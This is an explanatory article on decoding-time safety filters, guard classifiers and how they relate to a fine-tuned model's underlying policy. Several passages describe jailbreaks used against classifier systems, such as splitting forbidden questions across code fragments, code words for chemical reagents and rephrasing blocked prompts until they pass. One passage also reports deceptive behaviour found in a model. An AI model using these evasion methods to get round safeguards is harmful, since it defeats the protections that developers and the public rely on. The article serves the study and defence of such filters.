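# Decoding-time safety filters and the underlying policy of fine-tuned language models

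## What are a safety filter and the policy underneath it?

A decoding-time safety filter is software that checks or steers a language model's output during decoding, the stage at which the model generates text one small piece at a time. The filter may stop an answer, replace it with a refusal, or make some continuations less likely. It works from outside the model and does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves.

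Developers usually run such filters on models they have also trained to refuse harmful requests. Unlike training, a filter changes what reaches the user without changing the model, so saying that a filter "made the model safer" can mean several things. To distinguish these meanings, we need some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

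### How a language model generates text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.92 and "a" 0.02, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text. This process repeats with the longer text until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

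The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Harmful answers also have probabilities, which are tiny for most prompts but not all. Here, a model's "risky tendencies" are the probabilities it gives to harmful answers across the prompts people send it.

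Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In one of Lambert's examples, a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and one possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model also fits this definition. Its state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and its action is the next token. *SeqGAN* (2016) already described text generation this way, and *TreeBoN* (2024) states plainly that such a model is a policy. Language is a simple case in one respect, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

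Researchers can also treat the complete answer as a single action, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents both views. Filter designers face the same choice between judging finished answers and intervening at each token.

### How fine-tuning shapes the policy

A model's first training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then continued with stray facts about governors, treaties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

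That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the model learns to predict only the answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. It uses judgements about which of two answers is better, rather than example answers to copy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, set out the standard recipe. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labellers. It then trained a reward model, a second network that scores answers, on people's comparisons of answers. Finally, it had the fine-tuned model generate answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the fine-tuned model's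 weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. By Lambert's account, training the reward model used about 33,000 prompts and the final stage about 31,000.

The last stage maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

or in symbols

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r is the score from the reward model. The policy being trained is π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for an answer to π_ref's, averaged over the answers that π generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when π often produces text that π_ref would rarely produce.

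To see what β does, suppose a dubious request has only two possible answers, compliance and refusal, and the reference model refuses 30% of the time. The reward model scores a refusal 1 and compliance 0. A policy that refuses 60% of the time raises the average reward from 0.3 to 0.6, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.19. When β is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.10, well below the 0.3 gain in reward. When β is 2, the penalty is 0.38, which exceeds the gain, so training would stop short of 60%. The refusal rate that maximises the objective is 76% when β is 0.5 and 41% when β is 2.

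The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing too hard for its score makes the policy degenerate. Lambert lists the symptoms as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include the penalty, but *KTAE* (2025) notes that β is typically 0 in recent training on mathematical reasoning.

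The KL term keeps the new policy close to the reference model's behaviour, good or bad, and does not measure harm. Training can make the policy safer only through the demonstrations, the reward, or a separate cost model that scores harmfulness. Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals that earlier training produced.

### Weights, underlying policy, filtered system

The weights are a file of numbers, 405 billion of them in the larger Llama model above. The underlying policy is the function these numbers compute when the model runs without a filter. It takes any text and gives a probability for each possible next token. Users interact with the filtered system, which is the model and its filter together.

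*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) formalises this division. A generator produces an answer according to its policy, and a guard classifier, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, gives the answer a risk score. The user sees the answer if the score is below a set threshold and a refusal otherwise. The paper calls the pair a "compound system" and points out that its behaviour depends both on what the generator produces and on what the classifier can reliably judge.

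When the filter works token by token, the filtered system has its own next-token probabilities. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate symbols for the base policy and the filtered policy. Its filter removes each candidate token that would leave the answer too unlikely to end safely, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Both policies use the same weights, and switching the filter off restores the base policy exactly.

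In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one underlying model with two different sets of filters, as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they detect one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

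In Anthropic's tests of cyberattack tasks, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. The company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The two are the same model, so the difference comes from the safeguards rather than the weights. Anthropic also found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred from the shared model that Fable 5's would be similar. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published in November, again describes one model under two names.

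### Three meanings of "safer"

The claim that a filter made a model safer can mean three things. It may mean that users see fewer unsafe answers, which is a claim about the filtered system. It may mean that the model proposes fewer unsafe answers before filtering, which is a claim about the underlying policy and calls for a test with the filter removed. Or it may mean that the model itself has changed and now has different weights.

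Suppose a model generates 10,000 answers to a fixed set of prompts, and 3% of the answers are unsafe. A filter checks every finished answer and blocks 90% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Proposed by the model | Blocked by the filter | Shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Safe answers | 9,700 | 194 | 9,506 |
| All answers | 10,000 | 464 | 9,536 |

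Of the 9,536 answers shown, 30 are unsafe, or 0.31%, which is roughly a tenth of the bare model's rate. The model itself still proposes unsafe answers 3% of the time, because the filter doesn't change its weights. The filter also blocked 194 safe answers. These are false interventions, changes to answers that would have been safe without the filter, and they make up more than two fifths of everything it blocked. That share is high even though the filter blocks only one safe answer in fifty, because the model proposes far more safe answers than unsafe ones.

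Developers could retrain a second model until it proposes unsafe answers only 0.31% of the time, and run it with no filter. Users would see unsafe answers at the same rate from both models, but anyone able to run the models directly would get them about ten times as often from the first. The rate users see also depends on the policy under the filter. If the first model's unsafe share rose from 3% to 10% and the filter stayed just as accurate, users would see 100 unsafe answers among 8,920, or 1.1%.

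A change in weights is, by itself, weak evidence that a model has become safer. Fine-tuning a model on cooking recipes changes its weights, but its rate of unsafe answers may fall, rise or stay the same. A model can also propose fewer unsafe answers without any change to its weights. Developers often place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text, and one that asks for caution can lower the rate of unsafe answers. The model's function from text to probabilities is unchanged and only its input differs, so the old rate returns when the instructions are removed.

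It is not always clear which of these a published figure measures. Ball and Haupt, who study the compound system, give every blocked answer the best possible score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness, whatever the generator wrote. This is a sound way to measure what users get, but a good harmlessness score can then come from either a cautious generator or a filter that blocks many answers. If the filter judges finished answers, evaluators can separate the two by recording each answer before the filter acts. If the filter intervenes at every token, the model never completes the answer it would have given alone, so evaluators have to run it again with the filter off. Anthropic includes unfiltered results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report that accompanies the model. It found that the model, "when operating without safeguards", was somewhat more capable than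 its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests.

### Why developers use filters

The reasons to use a filter rather than retrain the model are largely practical, even though a filter leaves the underlying policy unchanged. Fine-tuning is expensive, as Einbinder and colleagues point out. It can also damage a model's general abilities, and developers have to repeat it whenever the safety goal or the base model changes. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) raises the concern that new jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's refusals, may appear faster than developers can retrain. Because a filter is a separate component, its operator can change a threshold or swap in a new classifier while the model keeps running, and can set different limits for different customers, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

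A filter can also protect a model that someone else has fine-tuned. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents and have a cloud provider host it. The provider may not control the training data or want to retrain the model, but it can still check every answer before sending it. This is easiest when the filter needs only the text. Methods that add a steering signal to the model's internal calculations need closer access to the model and some adjustment to fit it. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) lists three weaknesses of existing decoding-time methods: limited transfer between models, extra computation for each answer, and some loss of usefulness. The extra computation continues for as long as the system runs, whereas retraining does most of its computation before release.

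## How is a decoding-time filter built?

Filters differ mainly in how much text they evaluate at a time. The coarsest filters accept or reject a finished answer. Others stop an answer partway through, delete its last few dozen tokens and regenerate them, or adjust the probability of every next token. The finer designs can correct an answer instead of discarding it.

### Gates on whole answers

The simplest filter is the gate described in the previous section, which withholds any answer whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The guard classifier that assigns the score is usually a fine-tuned language model, and its input often includes the prompt as well as the answer.

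When an answer fails the filter, the user may get a refusal, or an answer from a weaker model, as happens with Claude Fable 5. In its launch announcement, quoted in the forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic promises to tell users about each such switch. The software can also resample from the same model until an answer passes, which keeps the relative probabilities of acceptable answers unchanged. The number of attempts depends on the underlying policy. The model needs 1.03 attempts on average if 97% of its answers to a prompt pass, but ten if only 10% pass, so resampling takes the most compute on the prompts that call for a filter.

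A guard's verdict also depends on what its developers count as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guard models that allow for different standards by labeling text safe, unsafe or controversial. To find controversial examples, the team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on different mixes of data and labeled text controversial where the two disagreed. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

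Accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of mode. The team measured it with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a classifier catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another public set, from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places. On English answers the same model averaged 83.9, against 79.9 for WildGuard, the best of the older guards in the comparison. However, Qwen's average uses whichever mode did better on each test, while an operator has to choose a mode without seeing the labels.

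### Guards that read a streaming answer

A filter that checks only finished answers makes the user wait for the whole text. Chat services normally show words as the model produces them, so many filters now check the answer as it is generated. For the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, Qwen attached two small classification layers to the end of a guard model. These layers label each token as it arrives, and the operator can cut the answer off at the first unsafe one. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, this version is only modestly less accurate than the one that checks complete answers.

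Streaming makes false alarms harder to control. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, applies the usual rule that a single alarm at any point marks the whole answer as unsafe. If a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, it will interrupt about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Real errors cluster, but longer answers still give the guard more chances to make one.

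Anthropic's researchers built a filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without harmlessness training wrote prompts and answers to cover the list. The team then had these examples paraphrased, translated and wrapped in known jailbreaks, and fine-tuned two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the team gradually replaced this estimate with the highest estimate so far, because an answer cannot resume once the filter has stopped it.

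The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service. One apparent success was due to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm, so the code that connects a classifier to the stream also needs testing.

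A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. The team chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on harmless conversations below fixed limits. When this version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human attackers never targeted this version, so the 3,000 hours of resistance were measured on the earlier system and the low refusal rate on this one.

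These results describe the filtered system, but Sharma and colleagues also tested the prototype's layers separately on a sample of the human attackers' prompts. A model without harmlessness training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the ordinary model, which had that training but no filter, to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The unfiltered rates are low because many attackers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which also made the answers less harmful. On these prompts, nearly all of the protection came from the filter rather than the underlying policy.

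### Cheaper guards that see the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two ways around the earlier design. Attackers scattered a forbidden question across pieces of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so the input classifier received only fragments. They also had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that its answers looked harmless to the output classifier. Such disguises reduce the model's capability by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a graduate-level science test without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks.

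The team's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. It caught more of the disguised content than the earlier pair of classifiers but took 50% more computation. To reduce this, the team added a small classifier in front of it that screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one, which makes the decision. Because the small classifier only flags exchanges for further review, the team could make it very sensitive without annoying users.

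The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it already computes while generating each token. The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines both scores. The two make different kinds of mistakes, so together they catch more than either alone.

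Each label in the probe's training data describes a whole exchange, but most harmful answers begin harmlessly. A standard training method would therefore penalise the probe for scoring those opening words as safe. To avoid this, the team gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. It also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one isolated high score could not stop an answer.

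| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if a single attack drew out answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The savings in computation are large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. The three newer systems differ by only a few discovered vulnerabilities, and the guarded models and the attackers' rewards also changed between tests. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found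 a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Self-assessment after the answer

In October 2026, Anthropic described a system that looks similar but does a different job. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude then generates an assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra computation because the results of processing the conversation are still in the model's KV cache, so it doesn't have to read the text again. A Chinese news report on the system, 凤凰网's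 *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%.

Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they do not count harm that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be high for automatic blocking. It would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, whereas the final version of the Constitutional Classifiers refuses about 500 of every million queries of all kinds. That many false alarms is more tolerable when sorting conversations before human review.

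According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic used self-assessment to block replies, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages were blocked and rephrase them until one passed. Anthropic therefore keeps the assessments hidden and groups them by customer every night. Accounts with repeated serious flags go to its safety team. The system can lead to action against an account, but it does not block or change Claude's replies.

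Unlike an external guard, this method uses an ability that is in Claude's own weights. Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments, first on examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. In the first stage, it calculated the training loss only on the assessment, not on the conversation, to avoid changing how Claude answers users. The quality of the judgement depends heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports that across four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

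### Going back and rewriting

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model back up and continue in a safer direction when a guard model finds a problem, so that the user isn't left with a fragment of an answer. The system holds the most recent tokens, 40 in the main experiments, in a buffer that the user cannot see. The guard checks the text after every 20 new tokens. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the buffer, returns the model to its state before the buffered tokens, and generates replacements. It can do this up to five times.

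Sampling again might produce the same kind of text, so the filter also has to steer the replacement. In the authors' preferred method, "introspection", the software shows the model its own partial answer and asks for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the buffer and becomes part of the answer. The model then continues, and text that follows an apology for a harmful answer is less likely to be harmful. The method changes only the model's input, as a cautious system prompt does.

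Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset for testing safety. They also combined the rollback system with two existing steering methods, ARGS and contrastive decoding. ARGS favours tokens with a high safety score. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores that a deliberately unsafe model gives each token. In the table, quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer over one it had written itself. The steering methods are shown at their strongest settings.

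| Method | When it acts | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | At every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Contrastive decoding | After a rollback | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| ARGS | At every token | 11.59% | 53.12 |
| ARGS | After a rollback | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Introspection | After a rollback | 4.53% | 55.95 |

With no intervention, 12.28% of answers in a preliminary test were harmful. Contrastive decoding applied to every token roughly halved that rate but ruined the answers. When applied only after the guard flagged a problem, it reduced the rate further and did far less damage to the answers. Much of the damage therefore came from steering text that had nothing wrong with it. The rollback methods differ less from one another, and introspection outperforms contrastive decoding in quality rather than safety.

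The buffer makes users wait for 40 tokens before they see anything and for another 40 after each rollback. The average wait with introspection was 57 tokens, or a little over two rollbacks for every five answers. Rollbacks were this frequent because the test prompts tend to elicit harmful answers, and ordinary conversations would trigger far fewer. The buffer also limits what the system can undo. If the guard detects a harmful set of instructions only after 60 tokens, the user has already seen the first 20. A longer buffer would catch more harmful text before users see it, but everyone would wait longer.

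### Steering each token with a safety value

The most fine-grained filters act on every token before the model adds it. They must estimate how each candidate token would affect the finished answer. The usual measure is the safety value V, the probability that the answer will end up safe if the model adds this token and then completes the answer without further filtering. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates something close to 1 − V, but uses it only to decide whether to stop generation.

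V depends on the underlying policy, because the same half-finished sentence may lead to a safe answer from one model and a dangerous answer from another. To estimate V, developers have the model generate many answers, label each finished answer as safe or unsafe, and train a small network to predict the label from the model's internal state at each token. They need a new estimate whenever they replace or retrain the model.

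The tilted policy uses V to adjust all the probabilities smoothly. If π(y) is the model's probability for the next token y, the tilted policy is

π_w(y) = π(y) · exp(w · V(y)) / Z.

Z is the sum of π(y) · exp(w · V(y)) over all tokens and makes the new probabilities add up to one. When w is 0, the probabilities stay the same, and as w grows, they concentrate on the safest tokens.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple goal. Suppose we want next-token probabilities q that make the average safety value high while staying close to the model's own. We can write this as maximising

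Σ q(y) · V(y) − (1/w) · KL(q ‖ π).

This has the same form as the fine-tuning objective in the previous section, with V in place of the reward and 1/w in place of β. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

−(1/w) · Σ q(y) · log[ q(y) / (π(y) · exp(w · V(y))) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z · π_w(y), so the whole expression becomes

(1/w) · log Z − (1/w) · KL(q ‖ π_w).

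The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π_w. The tilted policy is therefore the unique best choice.

The same argument applies to complete answers, with the reward in place of V. The earlier example, in which a model refuses 76% of the time when β is 0.5, comes from this formula. For real answers, however, Z would be a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of 100 tokens. Fine-tuning approaches the ideal policy by adjusting weights, while decoding-time methods approximate it one token at a time, so they only need to sum over the vocabulary. The token-by-token version differs from the ideal policy because V assumes that the unsteered model will write the rest of the answer.

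ARGS is blunter. As Einbinder and colleagues describe it, the method takes the model's most probable candidates and gives each the score

π(y) + w · V(y).

It then picks the candidate with the highest score, so it makes no random draw.

Value-filtered decoding, Einbinder and colleagues' own method, replaces the smooth adjustment with a cut-off at a threshold τ:

π_τ(y) = π(y) / Z_τ if V(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

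Here Z_τ is the total probability of the remaining tokens. Among all policies that never choose a token below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model, because rescaling preserves the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities and any other choice would change them.

Suppose the model is choosing between four tokens.

| Token | Safety value V | Model alone | Tilted, w = 2 | Filtered, τ = 0.5 |
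|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Average safety value | | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The tilted probability of token B is 0.30 × exp(2 × 0.90), or 1.81, divided by the total for all four tokens, 3.64, which gives 0.50. Token A, the most likely token under the original model, leads to an unsafe answer four times out of five, yet the tilted policy still picks it about one time in five. The filter never picks A, and leaves B twice as likely as C, as in the original model. ARGS with a weight of 2 always picks B. With a weight of 0.2 it would pick A, and with a weight above 5 it would pick D, which has a low probability under the original model, for a small gain in safety.

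A developer could instead vary the strength of the tilt, using only enough to raise the average safety value to a target. With a target of 0.5, the model in the example would get no tilt, since its average is already 0.54, and it would still choose token A half the time. An average can meet the target despite a dangerous token if several other tokens are safe, which a limit on each token would prevent.

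The two methods also respond differently to errors in V. If every estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1, the tilted policy can shift by at most about 10 percentage points of probability when w = 2 and about 46 when w = 10. The filter's output in the example would not change, because no token has a value within 0.1 of the threshold. But if token A had a true value of 0.45, the same error could raise its estimate above the threshold and restore its full probability of 0.50. The filter is therefore robust to errors in V unless many tokens have values near the threshold.

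### Limiting false interventions

Einbinder and colleagues wanted a filter that mostly leaves safe answers alone. They count a false intervention when the model, left to itself, would have produced a safe answer, but V falls below the threshold somewhere along the way. Their theorem limits how often this can happen:

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ τ/(1 − τ) × average of (1 − p)/p.

Here p is the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over safe answers. If every prompt has p = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, the limit is (0.3/0.7) × (0.1/0.9), or 4.8%.

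The proof tracks the odds that the answer will turn out unsafe. These odds start at 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9, and are 21 times higher, at 7 to 3, when V has fallen to 0.3. The proof needs to establish how often the odds can rise this much in an answer that still ends safely.

Write V for the current safety value and V(y) for its value after the next token y. Among answers that end safely, y comes next with probability π(y) · V(y)/V, since tokens that lead to safety are over-represented. The same token multiplies the odds of an unsafe ending by

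[(1 − V(y))/V(y)] · [V/(1 − V)].

Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all tokens gives

Σ π(y) · (1 − V(y))/(1 − V) = 1,

because the average of V(y) over the model's own choices is V. So among safe answers, the odds are as likely to be pulled up as down, in the sense that their expected value after the next token equals their present value. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that a martingale that is never negative has at most a 1 in K chance of ever reaching K times its starting value. With K = 21, that is 4.8%.

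The bound doesn't depend on the answer's length, so false alarms can't build up token by token as they do in an ordinary streaming guard. But the bound is weak on risky prompts. If the model answers a prompt safely only half the time, the odds start at 1 to 1 and need to rise only 2.3-fold before the filter intervenes, so it may disturb up to 43% of the safe answers. Raising the threshold τ also loosens the bound. With p = 0.9, it goes from 4.8% at τ = 0.3 to 11% at τ = 0.5.

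A second theorem states that filtering never lowers the chance of a safe answer, because removing tokens with low safety values can only raise the average value of those that remain. A perfect V would be either 0 or 1 once an answer is complete, so a filter with any threshold above zero would let the model finish only safe answers.

Both theorems require a perfect V, which nobody has. An estimate can dip at random during a harmless answer, and such dips become likely over hundreds of tokens. The estimate after the next token also may not equal the current one on average, in which case the proof no longer shows that the odds are a martingale. A filter with a poor estimate can therefore interrupt many more safe answers than the formula allows.

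### Calibrating a learned safety value

One solution is to choose the threshold by experiment, with a method called conformal risk control. The developer collects safe answers that the model generated without the filter and records the lowest estimated V in each. The filter would have disturbed an answer exactly when this minimum is below the threshold. The developer then chooses an acceptable rate of false interventions, α, and uses the highest threshold that the method permits for that rate. With 999 safe answers and an α of 5%, at most 49 of them may have a minimum below the threshold.

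The probability of a false intervention on a new safe answer is then at most α. This holds however bad the estimate of V is, because the calibration uses the estimate's actual behaviour. But if a bad estimate often dips in harmless answers, the threshold has to be very low, and many unsafe answers will pass.

The guarantee depends on new prompts resembling those in the calibration set. If users start asking about other subjects, or in another language, the rate may rise above α until the developer calibrates again. The rate is also an average over all safe answers, so a filter with an overall rate of 5% could disturb 1% of safe answers about cooking and 40% of those about chemistry.

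The filter samples a batch of candidate tokens from the model instead of calculating V for the entire vocabulary. It estimates V for each candidate and keeps the first one above the threshold. If none passes, it keeps the candidate with the highest value, so generation continues even when the filter has found nothing acceptable. The theoretical safety guarantee does not cover that case.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with three fairly small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from BeaverTails and two similar datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared value filtering with ARGS and with controlled decoding and CARDS, two methods that approximate the tilted policy. All four methods used the same estimate of V, so the comparison tested how each method used it.

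Value filtering kept answers closest in meaning to the model's unfiltered answers. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and in some cases better. The methods differed most on prompts where the unfiltered answer was already safe. On those prompts, the other methods made answers less helpful and sometimes less safe, while value filtering did little damage. The measured rate of false interventions stayed close to the chosen α.

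In another test, the authors added random noise to the estimates of V. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers, first with the normal estimates and then with noise twice as large as V's usual variation within an answer.

| Prompts | No filter | Value filter | Value filter, noisy | Controlled decoding | Controlled decoding, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
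| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Value filtering did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels and three datasets. Most figures have a standard error of about two percentage points, so several of the gaps are small by comparison. The authors also ran controlled decoding at a tilt of only 0.2, the weakest setting they used, to match the threshold of the value filter. A stronger tilt might have made more answers safe while lowering their quality further.

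The safety gains in the table were obtained with a high allowance for false interventions, with α set to 45% for HH-RLHF, 85% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 65% for BeaverTails. At those settings the filter may alter roughly half or more of the answers that were already safe, though many of the changes may be slight, since replacing a single token counts as an intervention.

All of these percentages depend on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled the answers used to train the estimate of V and also classified which answers in the experiments were harmless. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the filter will have learned to miss it too, and the experiments will not show this.

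## Does a filter change the model it sits on?

A filter used only at inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users, does not change the model's weights. Most filters block, delete or reweight tokens after the model has calculated a probability for every possible next token, so the model calculates the same probabilities for the same text with or without the filter. Methods that add a steering signal to the model's internal calculations do change these probabilities, but the effect ends when the operator turns them off.

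This only partly settles the question, because a filter changes which texts the model has to continue. It also leaves open whether users would see any difference in behavior between a retrained model and a filtered one.

### How a filter changes what the model reads

Every token in an answer becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dubious request with "Sure" 40% of the time and "Sorry" 60% of the time. It gives harmful instructions half the time after "Sure" and 2% of the time after "Sorry". Without a filter, 21% of its answers are harmful. A filter that only removes "Sure" from the first position cuts this to 2%. The model would still give harmful instructions half the time after "Sure", but the filter prevents it from starting that way. Measuring harmful output with the filter on would therefore greatly underestimate the risk in the underlying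 policy.

A filter can still affect an answer after it is switched off. In Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding, every token that passes the filter has a safety value of at least τ. If the operator switched the filter off halfway through an answer, the model would therefore still finish safely with probability at least τ, provided the safety values are accurate. This protection does not carry over to a new conversation.

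Filtered context matters more for agents, which are language models that work in steps and call tools such as a web browser or a file system. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard reads the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. If it blocks the action, the software sends the agent a short explanation and the agent proposes again, up to a fixed number of retries. The weights and the screen are the same on the second attempt, so only the added explanation can make a different action more likely.

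The content of that explanation affects how well the agent recovers. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls with a procedure proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model corrected blocked calls more often when the denial named the unmet obligation than when it gave no reason. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, no call that the formal rules forbid went through, and task success did not change significantly when the agent received feedback. The guard checks only tool calls, so the agent can still write something harmful in its reply.

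*ToolSafe* (2026) measures the entropy of next-token probabilities in an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B. Entropy is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads probability over many. Without feedback, entropy fell as the agent moved towards harmful tool calls, but it rose when a guard inserted feedback. The paper interprets this rise as room for safer reasoning, but higher entropy shows only that the agent was less certain. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison in the paper, in which fuller feedback made the agent safer and more useful.

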